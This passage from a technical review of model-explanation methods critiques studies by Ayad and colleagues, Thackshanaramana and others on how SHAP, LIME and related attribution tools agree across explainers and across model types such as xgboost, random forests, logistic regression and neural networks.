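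Ayad and colleagues also scored the explainers against what they call the ground truth, but these scores should be interpreted with caution. When the outcome depends only on X1, they set the correct importance of X2 equal to its correlation with X1. If that correlation is 0.9, an explainer that correctly reports that the model ignores X2 scores poorly. In the exclusive-or data, they expect equal credit for both features and criticise the SHAP methods for favouring one. But one feature has a mean of 0 and the other a mean of 1, so unequal Shapley values may be right.

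They then explained random forests trained on four real data sets and compared each explainer's ten most important features. On the census data, all the explainers shared at least nine of the ten, but any two lists of ten must share nine because the data have only 11 features. The German credit data, with 23 features, are a better test. The SHAP methods all chose the same ten features, and KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP gave seven of them the same rank. LIME's list had only six features in common with the SHAP list, though two random lists would share about four. On a heart disease data set with 13 features, KernelSHAP and Tree Interpreter ranked the top ten identically, which fits the close agreement between Saabas and SHAP that Loecher and Qi found on 164 data sets.

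The study was also meant to cover class imbalance and feature type, but it reports no result that isolates the effect of either. The simulated features are all continuous, and the real data sets differ in size, number of features, imbalance and share of categorical features all at once.

### Agreement between different models

The comparisons so far apply several explainers to one model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) tests whether explanations of the same prediction differ between models. Thackshanaramana trained xgboost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and logistic regression on 24 data sets, and kept the test rows for which all five models predicted the same class. The study then compared the attributions of every pair of models by rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the features identically, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

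Explanations from two tree models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree model and logistic regression. For 200 people in the census data, the main reasons for XGBoost's predictions were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression were education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation.

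The study used TreeSHAP for the four tree models and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for logistic regression, so only the comparisons between a tree model and logistic regression mixed explainers. TreeSHAP computes path-dependent averages by default, while KernelSHAP computes interventional ones, and this mismatch may account for part of the gap between the tree models and logistic regression.

Such an effect can be large. In the running example, path-dependent TreeSHAP applied to tree B and KernelSHAP applied to tree A rank the two features in opposite orders for 27% of rows and in the same order for the rest, although the trees compute the same function. With only two features, each row's rank correlation is either 1 or −1, so the average is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and the example is an extreme case.

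Thackshanaramana offers three pieces of evidence that the gap is real:

- **Repeated runs.** KernelSHAP's attributions varied far less between runs than attributions varied between models. This rules out sampling noise as the main cause, but not a systematic difference between the two explainers.
- **The same data split.** Two xgboost models trained on the same rows with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, against 0.369 for xgboost and logistic regression. But the study used default settings, under which xgboost uses every row and column and the seed changes nothing. The comparison was in effect between a model and itself. A fairer baseline is the correlation of 0.734 between xgboost and LightGBM.
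- **LIME for every model.** On five of the data sets, the study explained all the models with LIME. The correlation was 0.658 between trees and 0.580 between a tree and the linear model, so the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

Only the LIME test removes the mismatch between explainers. The correlation between trees hardly changed, but the correlation between trees and the linear model rose considerably, as one would expect if using two explainers had lowered it. Thackshanaramana's explanation is instead that LIME makes all models look more alike because it fits a linear model around each row. The choice of five data sets may also matter, since the study doesn't report the SHAP gap for those five alone.

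A further experiment, which added neural networks, suggests that some of the disagreement is real. The average correlation between a linear model and a neural network was 0.509, and the mismatch cannot be responsible because TreeSHAP cannot explain either model. But two neural networks had a correlation of only 0.552, which does not fit the claim that the type of model is what matters.

The study also presents a proof that attributions for two tree models converge as the training data grow. The proof assumes that TreeSHAP values depend only on a model's predictions, which is false for the path-dependent version.

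Faithful explanations of these models should also differ somewhat. The study counts two predictions as the same if they fall in the same class, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 match. A linear model and a boosted ensemble that agree on the class can still compute very different functions. If a lender's xgboost model rejects an applicant because of payment history, an explanation that names payment history is correct even if a logistic regression would have rejected the same applicant because of income.

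### Comparing an xgboost model with another kind of model

A comparison of two models can be fair even if it uses a different tool for each, as long as the tools compute the same quantity. Interventional TreeSHAP can explain the xgboost model. For logistic regression, each feature's interventional attribution in log-odds is its coefficient times its difference from the background mean, so no sampling is needed. KernelSHAP can estimate the same kind of value for a neural network, and repeated runs show how much of any difference is noise. All the explanations must use the same background rows and output scale, because attributions in log-odds and in probability can rank features differently. Comparing two xgboost models trained on different random samples of the rows also helps show how much disagreement to expect when the type of model stays the same.

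One explainer can describe some models better than others. In a simulation by Selbæk and Hammer where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, adding up partial dependence curves reproduced 89% of the variance in the predictions of gradient boosting and 91% for a random forest, but only 54% for a neural network and 62% for a support vector machine, another model with smooth outputs. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it, that trees are easier to describe because their predictions on unrealistic rows stay within the range of their leaf values, while smooth models can extrapolate far beyond the data. If the curve for income is steeper in a neural network than in an xgboost model, the difference may come from combinations of features that no applicant has.
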